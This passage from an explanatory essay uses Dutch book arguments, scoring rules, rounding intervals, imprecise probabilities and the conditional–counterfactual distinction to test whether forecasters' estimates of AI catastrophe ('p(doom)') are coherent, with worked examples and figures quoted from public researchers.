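A forecaster whose figures cohere can't be exposed to a sure loss in this way. If her overall probability were 45%, each of the four bets would have an expected value of zero on her own probabilities, and so would any package of them. A package that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the general theorem to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955, and notes that the argument for coherence needs it. If coherent people were equally exposed to sure losses, avoiding those losses would be no reason to be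 coherent.

A related argument concerns how a forecaster responds to new information. Suppose she puts the risk at 60% given early AGI, but plans to lower her figure to 45% if AGI does arrive early. A bookmaker can sell her the called-off bet at 60 cents now and buy it back at 45 cents later. With a side bet on early AGI to spread the loss, she loses 7.5 cents whether or not AGI is early. According to the encyclopedia, van Fraassen pointed out that the scheme works only if she has settled on the 45% in advance. If she finds herself at 45% in 2030 without having planned it, that does not show that her earlier figures were incoherent.

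### What the bets prove

The holder of a ticket on catastrophe, like the holder of Jeffrey's ticket on Mars, might not live to cash it, and if the catastrophe is extinction she certainly won't. A person would therefore gladly sell tickets on extinction at almost any price, however likely she thought it was, so we couldn't infer her credence from the price. The problem is milder if the catastrophe leaves survivors, but the seller still has the buyer's money for years before she has to pay anything, so a ticket may be worth more to sell than to buy.

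She can also refuse to bet, and if she does bet, the trades might run the other way. Someone who let her buy the plain ticket at 25 cents and sell the two called-off bets at 60 and 30 would guarantee her a profit of 35 or 5 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech Book". If a possible sure loss were enough to show that something is wrong with her figures, a possible sure gain would seem to count in their favor.

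These objections succeed against the idea that incoherence is bad because it costs money, but they are weaker against an interpretation that many philosophers trace to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned the argument briefly in 1926. Ramsey thought that a person whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how someone presented the same options. The person with the 25% does this. Together, the two called-off bets pay $1 if there is a catastrophe and nothing otherwise, as the plain ticket does. She values the plain ticket at 25 cents but is willing to end up paying 30 or 60 cents for the pair. Those valuations conflict even if no bookmaker exists and no one will ever settle the bets.

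This interpretation still assumes that someone who accepts each bet separately should accept them all together, and people sometimes have good reasons not to. The encyclopedia describes a man with four dollars who needs two for his bus fare. He might risk two dollars on either of two wagers but not on both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. This hardly matters when the stakes are a few cents, but it matters more to the logic of the argument, which is supposed to prove that probabilities add up and begins by assuming that the values of bets do. The encyclopedia concludes that, under idealised assumptions about how beliefs guide choices, the argument establishes a defect in how a person evaluates her options, but not that she is irrational all things considered.

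### Figures that are certain to be less accurate

De Finetti's other argument uses scores instead of bets. The score for an overall probability is its squared error, counting a catastrophe as 1 and the absence of one as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 25% scores 0.75² = 0.5625 if there is a catastrophe and 0.25² = 0.0625 if there isn't. A conditional forecast is scored in the same way, but only if its condition holds, just as a called-off bet stands only in that case. The total is the sum of these scores.

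If AGI arrives early and a catastrophe follows, the figures 25%, 60% and 30% score 0.75² + 0.40² = 0.7225. The 30% plays no part, because its condition did not hold. Now compare them with 28%, 57% and 27%:

| Outcome | Score of 25%, 60%, 30% | Score of 28%, 57%, 27% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030, catastrophe | 0.7225 | 0.7033 |
| AGI before 2030, no catastrophe | 0.4225 | 0.4033 |
| AGI later or never, catastrophe | 1.0525 | 1.0513 |
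| AGI later or never, no catastrophe | 0.1525 | 0.1513 |

The second set does better in every row. She can know this today, without having a view on when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be.

The improvement is the same whether or not a catastrophe happens, and a little algebra explains why. Let p be the overall probability, r the conditional probability whose condition turns out to hold, and c the outcome, 1 or 0. Raise p by an amount d and lower r by the same amount. Then

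(p + d − c)² + (r − d − c)² = (p − c)² + (r − c)² − 2d(r − p − d)

The last term, which is the improvement, contains r − p but not c. The value of r − p is 0.35 if AGI is early and 0.05 if it isn't, which are the sure losses from the bets in dollars. Any shift of less than 5 percentage points therefore improves the score in all four outcomes.

The forecaster with 38% could also improve her total score in all four outcomes, if her forecast of early AGI were scored too. She could do this by moving her overall probability to 41%, her two risks to 57% and 27%, and her weight on early AGI to 49%. Her overall probability would then be less than one percentage point from the weighted average.

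No rival set of figures is certain to have a smaller squared error than coherent figures. If a person's credence is p and she reports x, she expects a squared error of p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which equals (x − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest when x = p, so on her own probabilities she expects the smallest error from reporting what she believes. Rival figures that were certain to have a smaller error would also have a smaller expected error, which is impossible.

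The table shows that she has no reason to keep her current figures, but de Finetti's argument does not determine which figures she should adopt instead. The 28%, 57% and 27% in the table imply a weight of only 1/30, or about 3%, on early AGI, which she may find absurd. If so, she would have to look for a different revision, perhaps one that raises the overall probability much further.

Some alternatives to squared error are plainly unsuitable. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone with a credence of 25% would expect to do best by reporting 0%. Levinstein, drawing on a theorem of Schervish's, gives a practical reason for using the usual scores, such as squared error. Under natural assumptions, averaging the losses from all the decisions that a credence might guide produces the same measures of inaccuracy that philosophers already found acceptable.

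Suppose, for example, that a precaution costs t dollars and would prevent a $1 loss if the bad event occurs. A person with credence p in the event takes the precaution if p is greater than t. If the event occurs and she hasn't taken it, she is 1 − t worse off than she could have been. If the event doesn't occur and she has taken it, she has wasted t. If all values of t from 0 to 1 are equally likely, her average loss is (1 − p)²/2 when the event occurs and p²/2 when it doesn't, which is half the squared error. This partly answers the objection that nobody can collect on a bet after extinction, because people use their credences earlier, when they decide which precautions to pay for.

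Both arguments rely on a finite list of scenarios. The range rule can fail for infinite lists when probabilities are only finitely additive, meaning they add up across any finite number of incompatible scenarios but not necessarily across infinitely many. De Finetti and Leonard Savage declined to require that probabilities also add up across infinitely many scenarios, partly because this stronger rule forbids giving every whole number the same probability. In *The extent of non-conglomerability of finitely additive probabilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane split any finitely additive probability into a part that obeys the stronger rule and a part with no component that obeys it. The share of the second part limits how badly the range rule can fail. There is a Dutch book argument for the stronger rule, but it needs infinitely many bets, which nobody could place or settle.

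### Rounding

Forecasters usually give round numbers, and some, such as Paul Christiano, warn that theirs are rough. A forecaster who says "50%" may mean anything from 40% to 60%. Anyone checking her figures fairly has to allow for this before calling them inconsistent.

Suppose the forecaster's weight on early AGI is really somewhere between 40% and 60%, her risk with early AGI between 55% and 65%, and her risk otherwise between 25% and 35%. The lowest possible total combines the low end of all three:

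40% × 55% + 60% × 25% = 22% + 15% = 37%

The highest combines the high ends:

60% × 65% + 40% × 35% = 39% + 14% = 53%

Her overall probability of 38% is inside this interval, so rounding alone may explain the 7-point miss. An overall probability of 25% with the same three figures would still fail, because it is 12 points below the interval. Even if the 25% were a rounded 30%, it would be 7 points below.

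However, the person who first gave the 25% never stated a weight, so only the range test applies to her figures, and rounding could explain her miss. If her 30% might really be 25%, an overall probability of 25% is exactly at the edge of her range. She could keep that figure if she were certain that AGI will not arrive before 2030. Otherwise, she also needs to allow for rounding in the overall figure. The same rounding allowance can therefore be enough to excuse a small miss in the range test but still leave a large one in the weighted-average test, which is a reason to ask her for the weight.

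If rounding makes both risks 5 points too high, the total is also 5 points too high. A rounding error in the weight is multiplied by the gap between the risks, so with a gap of 30 points, an error of 10 points moves the total by 3. Together, these errors can move the total by 5 + 3 = 8 points on either side of 45%, giving a range of 37% to 53%. For the alignment figures of 5% and 60%, the gap is 55 points, and the same error in the weight would move the total by 5.5 points.

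Small probabilities need more care, because a few points can be several times the whole figure. The man who expects AI progress to level off reports a 1% overall risk, though his figures average to 5.9%. Suppose his 10% chance of continued progress could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, the 50% risk in that case from 45% to 55%, and the 1% risk otherwise from 0.5% to 1.5%. The total could then be as low as 2.7% or as high as 9.5%, about three and a half times as much. His overall figure of 1% is still too low, but it falls less than 2 points below that range, so anyone who excused every miss of under 5 points would overlook the error.

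It is best to set the allowance for rounding before doing the sum, because after a failure one can nearly always find some rounding that would remove it. These intervals are already generous, since they allow for all the rounding errors going in the same direction.

### Degrees of incoherence

If rounding cannot explain a miss, one may want to know how bad it is. De Finetti classified people's figures as coherent or incoherent, but did not measure how incoherent they were. The size of the guaranteed loss cannot measure this alone, because a bookmaker can double the loss by doubling every bet, even though the person's figures are no worse. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the guaranteed loss by a measure of how much betting it took, and look for the bets that make this ratio as large as possible.

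In one of their examples, someone will pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on an event and 60 cents for a $1 ticket against it. She pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses 20 cents. Dividing that loss by the sum of the two stakes, $2, gives a rate of incoherence of 0.1. Dividing by the largest single stake instead gives 0.2. Stakes of unequal size would give a lower rate, and if one stake were at least one and a half times the other, she would have no guaranteed loss.

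The forecaster with 38% loses 7 cents on three $1 bets and one 30-cent bet. Her rate is 0.07 / 3.30, or about 0.021, if we divide the loss by her total stakes. If we divide by her largest stake, the rate is 0.07, which is again the size of her miss.

Suppose she makes a second mistake of the same size about an unrelated subject. The bookmaker can now take 14 cents from her, but he needs twice as many bets to do it, so the rate stays at 0.021 if we divide by the total. If we divide by the largest stake instead, the rate rises from 0.07 to 0.14, which fits better with the thought that two mistakes are worse than one.

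The bets can also be measured in other ways. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) proposed two indices, one based on the rate at which the incoherent person loses and the other on the rate at which her opponent profits. One option in the later paper is to divide by the most that the incoherent person could lose on her bets. The drawback, which the paper illustrates with a sure thing, is that a small overpayment can get the same rate as a large one. Someone who pays $1.01 for a certain $1 can lose at most one cent, and does lose it, so her rate is 1, the same as if she had paid $2. Dividing by the stake gives the expected rates of 0.01 and 1.

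Any of these measures can mislead when some people have stated more figures than others. The person with 25%, 60% and 30% can be made to lose at most 5 cents for certain with a largest stake of $1, so her rate is 0.05. The forecaster with 38% has a rate of 0.07 and so appears more incoherent, although 25% is further than 38% from the 45% that 60% and 30% imply at even odds. The first person's rate is lower because she never said how likely early AGI was. If she added that it had a 50% chance, she would lose 20 cents in every case, and her rate would be 0.20. A person who gives only an overall probability has a rate of zero, but she deserves no credit for that. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about people who avoid inconsistency by refusing to have an opinion when they have evidence.

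There is also a dispute about whether such rates measure anything worth reducing. The philosopher Julia Staffel has used them to argue that people who can't be perfectly coherent still benefit from becoming more coherent. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) shares that aim but uses a different measure. Being open to a Dutch book is a sure sign that a person's credences guide her actions worse than they need to, but the amount she can lose in one is not a good measure of how well they guide her. The paper instead uses strictly proper scoring rules, such as squared error, under which a person expects the best score only if she reports her real credences. If the scores for accuracy and for practical value are similar enough, there is always some way of nudging incoherent credences towards coherence that is guaranteed to improve both.

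The example shows why the paper claims only that *some* way of making the figures less incoherent reduces the squared error in every outcome. Moving from 25%, 60% and 30% to 26%, 59% and 29% does so in all four outcomes, although the figures are still incoherent because 26% is below both risks. Raising the overall probability to 28% and leaving the two risks alone also brings the figures closer together, but it increases the squared error if no catastrophe happens.

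### Ranges in place of single figures

Some people would rather say "between 20% and 30%" than give one number. A person who says this may have a definite credence and be reporting it loosely, or she may have no definite credence. One can represent the second case by a set of probability functions, each of which gives an exact probability to every claim and obeys the rules of probability. Her range for catastrophe then runs from the lowest probability that any function in the set gives it to the highest.

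At a minimum, at least one probability function should fit all her ranges. Suppose her weight on early AGI is 40–60%, her risk of catastrophe is 55–65% if AGI is early and 25–35% otherwise, and her overall range is 20–30%. The first three ranges give totals from 37% to 53%, as in the rounding example, so no function fits all four. A bookmaker can exploit her even though she now buys only at the low end of each range and sells only at the high end. She sells a ticket on catastrophe at 30 cents, buys the called-off bets at 55 and 25 cents, and pays 12 cents for a ticket that pays 30 cents if AGI is early. She loses 7 cents in every case, which matches the gap between the top of her overall range, 30%, and the lowest total her other ranges allow, 37%.

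If her overall range were 30–40%, some probability functions would fit all her figures, and she would avoid the sure loss. But none of those functions gives catastrophe a probability below 37%, so her other figures rule out the part of the range from 30% to 37%. She could narrow the range to 37–40% without any new evidence about AI.

Wide ranges pass easily because they exclude little, which is also why they tell us little. Lohn describes an expert who is 0.001 certain of catastrophe, 0.003 certain that there won't be one, and ignorant about the rest. The expert's "Belief" in catastrophe is 0.001. Lohn defines "Plausibility" as what remains after subtracting the evidence against an outcome, which here is 0.997. Read as limits on a probability, these two figures would exclude almost nothing. Lohn also warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always limits on a probability, particularly after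 the opinions of experts who disagree have been combined, so one should find out what a range means before testing it.

Sets of probability functions can also produce estimates that look like a violation but aren't. Suppose a forecaster is sure that her overall probability is 40%, and she gives early AGI a 50% chance. Early AGI might be more dangerous than late AGI because there would be less time to prepare, or less dangerous because there would be fewer computers to run it on, and she has no idea which. Some functions in her set put the risk at 70% with early AGI and 10% otherwise, some put it at 10% and 70%, and the rest lie in between. Her estimate for each scenario therefore ranges from 10% to 70%, but every function averages to 40% overall.

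Her probability of catastrophe spreads out to the range from 10% to 70% whether she learns that AGI has come early or that it hasn't. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, study this effect, called dilation, in which learning any of the possible answers makes a person's probabilities less precise. It depends on her not knowing how the timing of AGI is related to the risk of catastrophe. If she were sure that timing made no difference to the risk, both conditional probabilities would be 40%, and her probability would stay at 40% whichever answer she learned.

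Dilation conflicts with a well-known result about exact probabilities, that free information is always worth having before a final decision. The forecaster would now buy a $1 ticket on catastrophe for 35 cents, since she values it at 40 cents. Suppose she is cautious and buys only when every function in her set values the ticket above its price. Once she learned when AGI arrived, whatever the answer, some functions would value the ticket at only 10 cents, and she would turn it down. She now considers the ticket a good bargain, so she might prefer not to find out. Some philosophers consider this a serious fault in the use of sets. Others think her later uncertainty is reasonable, if surprising, because she never knew how timing affected the risk and, once she learns the timing, has to rely on a view about it.

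Her exact total of 40% is consistent with her ranges of 10–70% for each case because each low risk in one case goes with a high risk in the other. Someone who saw only the ranges might think the 40% was falsely precise, since the ranges alone would allow any total from 10% to 70%. Anyone checking estimates given as ranges therefore has to ask which values go together.

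## Are the figures answers to the same question?

The range test and the weighted-average test are valid only if all of a person's figures concern the same event. People usually give their figures in separate interviews, sometimes years apart, to interviewers who phrase the question differently, so two figures can look inconsistent even when the speaker has not contradicted herself.

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and the general press took up p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported several estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The Nobel-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and the report gave no deadline for it. Anthropic's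 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The law of total probability doesn't constrain estimates from different people, who are free to disagree. One person could even hold all three views at once, because they concern different outcomes or periods. We can't tell whether Amodei is more worried than Hubinger, because Amodei was talking about a broader outcome with no deadline.

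### Outcomes

Extinction means no humans are left. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control against people's wishes, but they might leave people alive. Lasting loss of control is broader than takeover, because people might also hand decisions over gradually until they can't take them back. Extinction doesn't require a takeover, since someone could use an obedient AI to design a lethal virus. If a person puts takeover at 20% and extinction at 10%, the chance of at least one of them is from 20% to 30%, depending on how much they overlap.

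Suppose a forecaster defines "catastrophe" as extinction or lasting loss of control, and puts its probability at 10% with a coordinated slowdown and 40% without one. Elsewhere she gives a figure of 8%. Her overall probability of catastrophe should fall between 10% and 40%, but if the 8% was for extinction alone, the figures don't conflict, because extinction is only part of what she calls catastrophe and can be less likely.

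If the outcomes were swapped, so that the 10% and 40% were for extinction and the 8% was for catastrophe, they would still differ, but her figures would be inconsistent. Her overall probability of extinction would have to be at least 10%, and catastrophe, which includes extinction, can't be less likely than that. A mismatch in outcomes can therefore explain a low overall figure only if that figure is for the narrower outcome.

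Some figures cover only one cause. A blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives his p(doom) as 2.6%, but this is only the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He puts the chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. Comparing his 2.6% with another person's figure for all causes would understate his estimate of the total risk by a factor of about four.

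A question can also be about one person's death. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects estimates from well-known researchers. One is from Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who said "like 20 percent" in 2023 when an interviewer asked how likely she was to die from AI before 2100. She could die in a disaster that most people survive, so her estimate for human extinction might be lower than 20%.

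### Deadlines and dates

Extinction by 2035 would also count as extinction by 2100, so its probability cannot be higher. Hinton has given figures for both a shorter and a longer period. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that he told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". In a *Guardian* interview covered in October by 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese news report, he gave 10–20% for extinction within the coming decades.

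These figures are compatible. If the longer-term figure is 20%, 10 of the 20 percentage points belong to the first decade, and the risk in later decades, if people survive the first, is 10/90, or about 11%. If the longer-term figure is 10%, he would have to think that nearly all the danger comes in the first ten years. He may lean that way. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he told the BBC that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less.

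A deadline affects the scenario figures too. The invented forecaster's timeline figures, 60% with AGI before 2030 and 30% otherwise, implied an overall probability of 45%, but she gave 38%. Perhaps the 38% was for a catastrophe by 2040 and the other figures had no deadline. A catastrophe caused by AGI that arrives in 2045 would then count toward the 30% but not the 38%. Her figures are consistent if all of the 60% is for catastrophes by 2040 but only 16 points of the 30% are.

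People also change their minds, sometimes quickly. Robins (2025) explained his estimate in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* on 12 June 2025. By 23 June he had revised it to 3.38%, and in a conversation with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he went from 3% to 8%. Just over a year later his figure was 17.42%. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Checking an overall figure from one of these dates against conditional figures from another would compare beliefs the person held at different times.

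A figure can change just because time has passed. Suppose someone said in 2023 that there was a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, including a 2% chance of one before the end of 2026. If 2026 ends without a catastrophe, her estimate for 2050 should fall to 8/98, or about 8.2%, even if she has learned nothing else. Conversely, someone who repeats "10% within the next decade" every year means a different ten-year period each time.

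### Overlapping scenarios

A list with gaps leaves part of the overall probability unaccounted for. Overlap is harder to notice, because the weights can still add up to 100%. A forecaster might give 40% to "researchers solve alignment", 20% to "governments agree to a slowdown" and 40% to "an uncontrolled race". If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a slowdown in which researchers also solve alignment, she has counted those futures twice. The three scenarios then cover only 90% of the probability, and the missing 10% might belong to futures in which AI progress stalls by itself. Her weights add up to 100% only because the overlap and the gap are the same size. Asking her whether any two of the scenarios could both happen, and whether all three could fail to happen, will uncover both problems.

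### Headline figures that assume AGI

A person who gives a p(doom) of 50% may mean 50% if someone builds AGI. If she also thinks AGI has an 80% chance of being built, futures with AGI contribute 80% × 50% = 40 percentage points to her overall probability. Futures without AGI can add at most 20 more, so her overall probability must be between 40% and 60%, and a figure of 35% would contradict her other two. If only AGI could cause the catastrophe, her overall probability is 40%. If weaker AI could also cause it, say by helping someone make a biological weapon, and she puts that risk at 10% in futures without AGI, her overall probability is 40% + (20% × 10%) = 42%. She can therefore say "50%" in one interview and "42%" in another without contradicting herself.

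An 80% probability of AGI may apply only up to a certain date, such as 2050. The other 20% then includes futures in which AGI arrives later, and these may be just as dangerous. If a forecaster is sure that AGI will come eventually and that the risk of catastrophe will be 50% whenever it does, her overall probability of catastrophe is 50%, not the 40% she would get by multiplying 80% by 50%.

Published figures often take this form. In 2011, an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, how likely badly made AI was to have very bad consequences. His answer, "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", was for the year after "something like human level AI". Some of Paul Christiano's estimates are for the ten years after people build powerful AI. Readers who see only the numbers in a table can't tell this.

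Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim. By "it" they mean superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, and they are close to certain that it would kill everyone. The overall probability of catastrophe also depends on how likely anyone is to build it. Suppose a reader puts the risk at 95% if someone builds such a system, but gives governments a 60% chance of preventing that. If the risk is 5% when governments succeed, the reader's overall probability is 40% × 95% + 60% × 5% = 38% + 3% = 41%. Someone who agreed with this reader about the technology but thought prevention much less likely could arrive at 90%.

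*If Anyone Builds It* calls a single overall probability "defeatist" and prefers several, each assuming a different response that society could choose. One person may have a high p(doom) because she thinks the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because he thinks it can but won't. If most people are in the second group but everybody assumes that most are in the first, *If Anyone Builds It* warns, the high figures could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. It also rejects Hinton's suggestion, made in a video, that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident, and says such confidence would be "insane".

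A calculation supports their point about the two kinds of pessimist. Suppose one person puts the risk at 80% whether or not there is a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Another puts it at 10% with a ban and 90% without one, and gives a ban a 12.5% chance. The second person's overall probability is 1.25% + 78.75% = 80%, so both have the same p(doom), even though the first thinks a ban would not change the risk and the second thinks it would remove most of the danger.

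This is a good argument against reporting only the overall figure, but anyone who estimates the risk under each response and also says how likely each response is has implied an overall figure. Writers who want to influence which response society chooses could still leave out those probabilities. Whether a probability "if society chose this" is an ordinary conditional probability is a separate question.

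### One's own reading and other people's opinions

In a March 2023 CBS interview, Hinton refused to put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He joked that it was between "naught percent and 100 percent" and said only that it was "not inconceivable" (transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, 2023). Later that year, according to 凤凰网, he put the chance of catastrophic consequences at about 10%.

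In 2024 Hinton gave two numbers together. He said he actually thought the existential risk was "more than 50 percent", but that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He said a plausible figure that took into account the opinions of everybody he knew was about 10 to 20 percent. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the first number, and many news reports give only the second. A reader who saw them separately could easily conclude that Hinton had contradicted himself or changed his mind.

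The first number reflects Hinton's own reading of the arguments, and the second also takes into account the views of people who read them differently. Forecasters sometimes call the first an independent impression and the second an all-things-considered estimate. This check uses the all-things-considered estimate as the overall probability, because a credence should reflect all the evidence a person has, including other people's opinions.

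An invented researcher can show how mixing the two produces a false alarm. She puts the risk at 20% with a slowdown and 65% without one, and gives a slowdown a 22% chance, which makes about 55% overall. Her colleagues agree about the chance of a slowdown but put the two risks at 2% and 6%, or about 5% overall. She decides to give her own reading one fifth of the weight and theirs four fifths:

20% × 55% + 80% × 5% = 11% + 4% = 15%

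If she publishes the 15% next to her own 20% and 65%, the figures fail the range test, because she has deferred to her colleagues about the total but not about the conditional figures. If she weights the conditional figures in the same way, they become about 6% and 18%, and 15% falls between them.

Hinton claims little precision for his numbers. He told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that the 10–20% had no basis in science or research, Hinton replied, according to 凤凰网, that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. His two figures from 2024 don't conflict, but a test that depended on a few percentage points would require more precision than he claims for them.

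### Vitalik Buterin's two figures

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, appeared on Shapira's *Doom Debates*. According to someone who commented on the episode, he put his p(doom) at about 12% and the probability of extinction by 2050 at no less than 9%. The commenter divided one by the other. If every future with extinction by 2050 also counts as doom, then

P(extinction by 2050 | doom) = P(extinction by 2050) / P(doom) ≥ 9% / 12% = 75%

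The commenter thinks this is much too high. His own figures are 10% for extinction by 2050 and 60% for doom, a ratio of about 17%.

Buterin's figures are coherent, since the narrower outcome is less likely than the broader one and a conditional probability of 75% is possible. But they leave little room for other kinds of doom. Extinction after 2050 and every future in which people survive but permanently lose control can together account for at most 3 percentage points. He may believe that, or he may never have compared the two numbers.

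The commenter expected that on reflection Buterin would keep his 9% figure for extinction and raise his p(doom). His p(doom) would then have to rise to 18% to bring the conditional probability down to 50%, and to about 53% to bring it down to the commenter's 17%.

The 75% also depends on what Buterin meant by extinction. If he included extinction from nuclear war or a pandemic in which AI played no part, not all of the 9% is part of his 12%. If such causes account for 3 of the 9 percentage points, the conditional probability is 6/12, or 50%. Rounding also matters, because 8.5% divided by 13% is only 65%.

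Buterin's figures from different interviews may not be comparable, because he may have changed his mind between them. In an older interview, from 2024, the host of 80,000 Hours' podcast reminded him that he had put a "terrible outcome from AI, like extinction" at around 10% the year before. Buterin said he had probably come down to 9% or 8%, partly because AI had progressed more slowly than many people expected. If someone used that 8% as his p(doom) together with the 9% from *Doom Debates*, the conditional probability would be 9/8, or about 113%, which is impossible.

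### Reconciling figures before testing them

The outcome and the deadline come first in this procedure, because they determine what every later figure has to be about.

1. Write down each figure in the speaker's own words, with the question and the date. Other people's summaries tend to leave out the "if" and the deadline.
2. Choose one outcome, say which causes count, and note any figure that is for a narrower or broader one.
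3. Choose one deadline and do the same.
4. Look for a condition in the headline figure. If there is one, multiply the figure by the probability of the condition, then add the risk from the remaining cases, or an interval if the person hasn't given it.
5. Find out whether each figure is the person's own reading or also takes account of other people's opinions, and use the second kind throughout.
6. Set aside figures that the person has since revised. If the dates are far apart, ask which figures she still accepts.
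7. Check that exactly one of the scenarios must happen, and that by "if" she means "given that".
8. Decide how much rounding to allow, and only then apply the tests.

If two outcomes or deadlines still differ after this, but one contains the other, the figures can still show a violation, as they did for the forecaster who gave 8% for catastrophe. If neither contains the other, the check requires a new figure from the person.

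Suppose a researcher says "50%" on a podcast and "20%" in an essay published the same month. Both figures are for extinction by 2100, and both take account of her colleagues' opinions. But the 50% assumes AGI by 2100, which she considers 80% likely, so the figure to compare with her 20% is 40% (80% × 50%). If rounding could have shifted each number by up to 5 points, her 80% and 50% imply a total of at least 75% × 45%, or about 34%, while her 20% could stand for at most 25%. That still leaves a gap of about 9 points, so the three figures are inconsistent and she has to change at least one of them.

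## Is "if we slowed down" the same as "given that we slow down"?

*If Anyone Builds It* asks for a separate probability of catastrophe for each response society could choose. People answering will usually imagine society choosing a response, such as a slowdown, and ask what would follow. The law of total probability instead requires the probability of catastrophe in those futures where a slowdown actually happens.

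The two probabilities can differ a great deal. Patients who reach a hospital by ambulance are more likely to die there than patients who come by bus, because people call an ambulance when they are already very ill. The risk is high given that a patient came by ambulance, but it would have been higher if the same patient had taken the bus.

A counterfactual estimate is the probability of catastrophe if someone brought about a scenario. It differs from the conditional probability when the scenario would also be evidence about something else that affects the risk. For example, governments might agree to slow AI development because AI systems had already escaped their developers' control a few times. The agreement would then reduce the risk, but it would also be evidence that there had been alarming warnings.

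### A slowdown that is bad news

Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment is either hard or easy, and gives each a probability of 50%. If it is hard, he expects frightening failures early on, so he thinks governments agree to a slowdown in 60% of hard worlds but only 10% of easy ones. In a hard world, he puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% with a slowdown and 90% without one. In an easy world, he puts it at 2% and 10%. His views fill in this table for 1,000 equally likely futures:

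| Alignment | Slowdown | Futures | Risk | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Hard | No | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Easy | Yes | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| Easy | No | 450 | 10% | 45 |
| Total | | 1,000 | | 376 |

Of the 350 futures with a slowdown, 151 end in catastrophe, so his conditional probability of catastrophe given a slowdown is about 43%. Of the 650 without one, 225 end in catastrophe, or about 35%. His overall probability is about 38%, which matches the result from the law of total probability: 35% × 43.1% + 65% × 34.6% = 37.6%.

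Suppose someone could bring about a slowdown in all 1,000 futures. Half of the 500 hard ones and 2% of the 500 easy ones would end in catastrophe, for a total of 250 + 10 = 260, or 26%. If someone could prevent a slowdown in all of them, there would be 450 + 50 = 500 catastrophes, or 50%.

So he can say that a slowdown would cut the risk from 50% to 26%, and also that he would be more worried than he is now if he heard that one had begun. Alignment is hard in 300 of the 350 futures with a slowdown, so the news would raise his credence that alignment is hard from 50% to 86%, which outweighs the slowdown's benefit. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It gives him no reason to oppose a slowdown, since opposing one wouldn't make alignment easier.

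Checking the forecaster's figures as if his counterfactual risks were conditional probabilities produces two false alarms. He said that a slowdown would cut the risk from 50% to 26%, that it has a 35% chance of happening, and that his overall probability is 38% (37.6% before rounding). The weighted average of the counterfactual risks is 35% × 26% + 65% × 50% = 41.6%, so his overall probability seems to be 4 percentage points too low. The weight he gave a slowdown also seems to be (37.6 − 50) / (26 − 50), or about 52%, rather than the 35% he stated.

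The 4 points arise because most of the slowdowns he expects are in hard worlds, where a slowdown lowers the risk by 40 points, and few are in easy ones, where it lowers the risk by 8. A slowdown would lower the risk by an average of 24 points across all 1,000 futures, but the average is about 35.4 points across the 350 futures that have one. Multiplying the difference by the 35% chance of a slowdown gives 35% × (35.4 − 24), or about 4 points.

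If a slowdown lowered the risk by the same number of points in both kinds of world, there would be no false alarm. Suppose it lowered the risk in hard worlds by only 8 points, from 90% to 82%, as it does in easy worlds. The counterfactual figures would be 42% with a slowdown and 50% without one, and their weighted average would be 47.2%, which equals his overall probability. Yet his conditional probability given a slowdown would be 71%, not 42%. Someone's figures can therefore pass the weighted-average test without being conditional probabilities.

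The cause of a change in the weight matters too. Suppose a new president favours a slowdown for reasons unconnected with alignment, and this raises the chance of a slowdown by 20 points in both kinds of world. The forecaster's overall probability of catastrophe should fall by 20% × 24 = 4.8 points, to 32.8%. Suppose instead that researchers report alarming failures, and the forecaster raises his credence that alignment is hard from 50% to 70%. His probability of a slowdown rises from 35% to 45%, but his overall probability of catastrophe also rises, to 49%.

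A slowdown could also be evidence that governments are better than expected at handling other dangers from AI, because they were able to agree to slow down. In that case, the conditional probability of catastrophe would be lower than the counterfactual one.

### An overall probability outside both estimates

The first forecaster's 38% at least lies between his counterfactual figures, 26% and 50%. A colleague of his also thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. She thinks a slowdown would cut the risk from 70% to 10% in a hard world, because researchers would use the time. It would raise the risk from 10% to 50% in an easy world, perhaps because careful companies would stop while a reckless project carried on in secret. She trusts governments to know which world they are in, so she expects a slowdown in every hard world and in no easy one.

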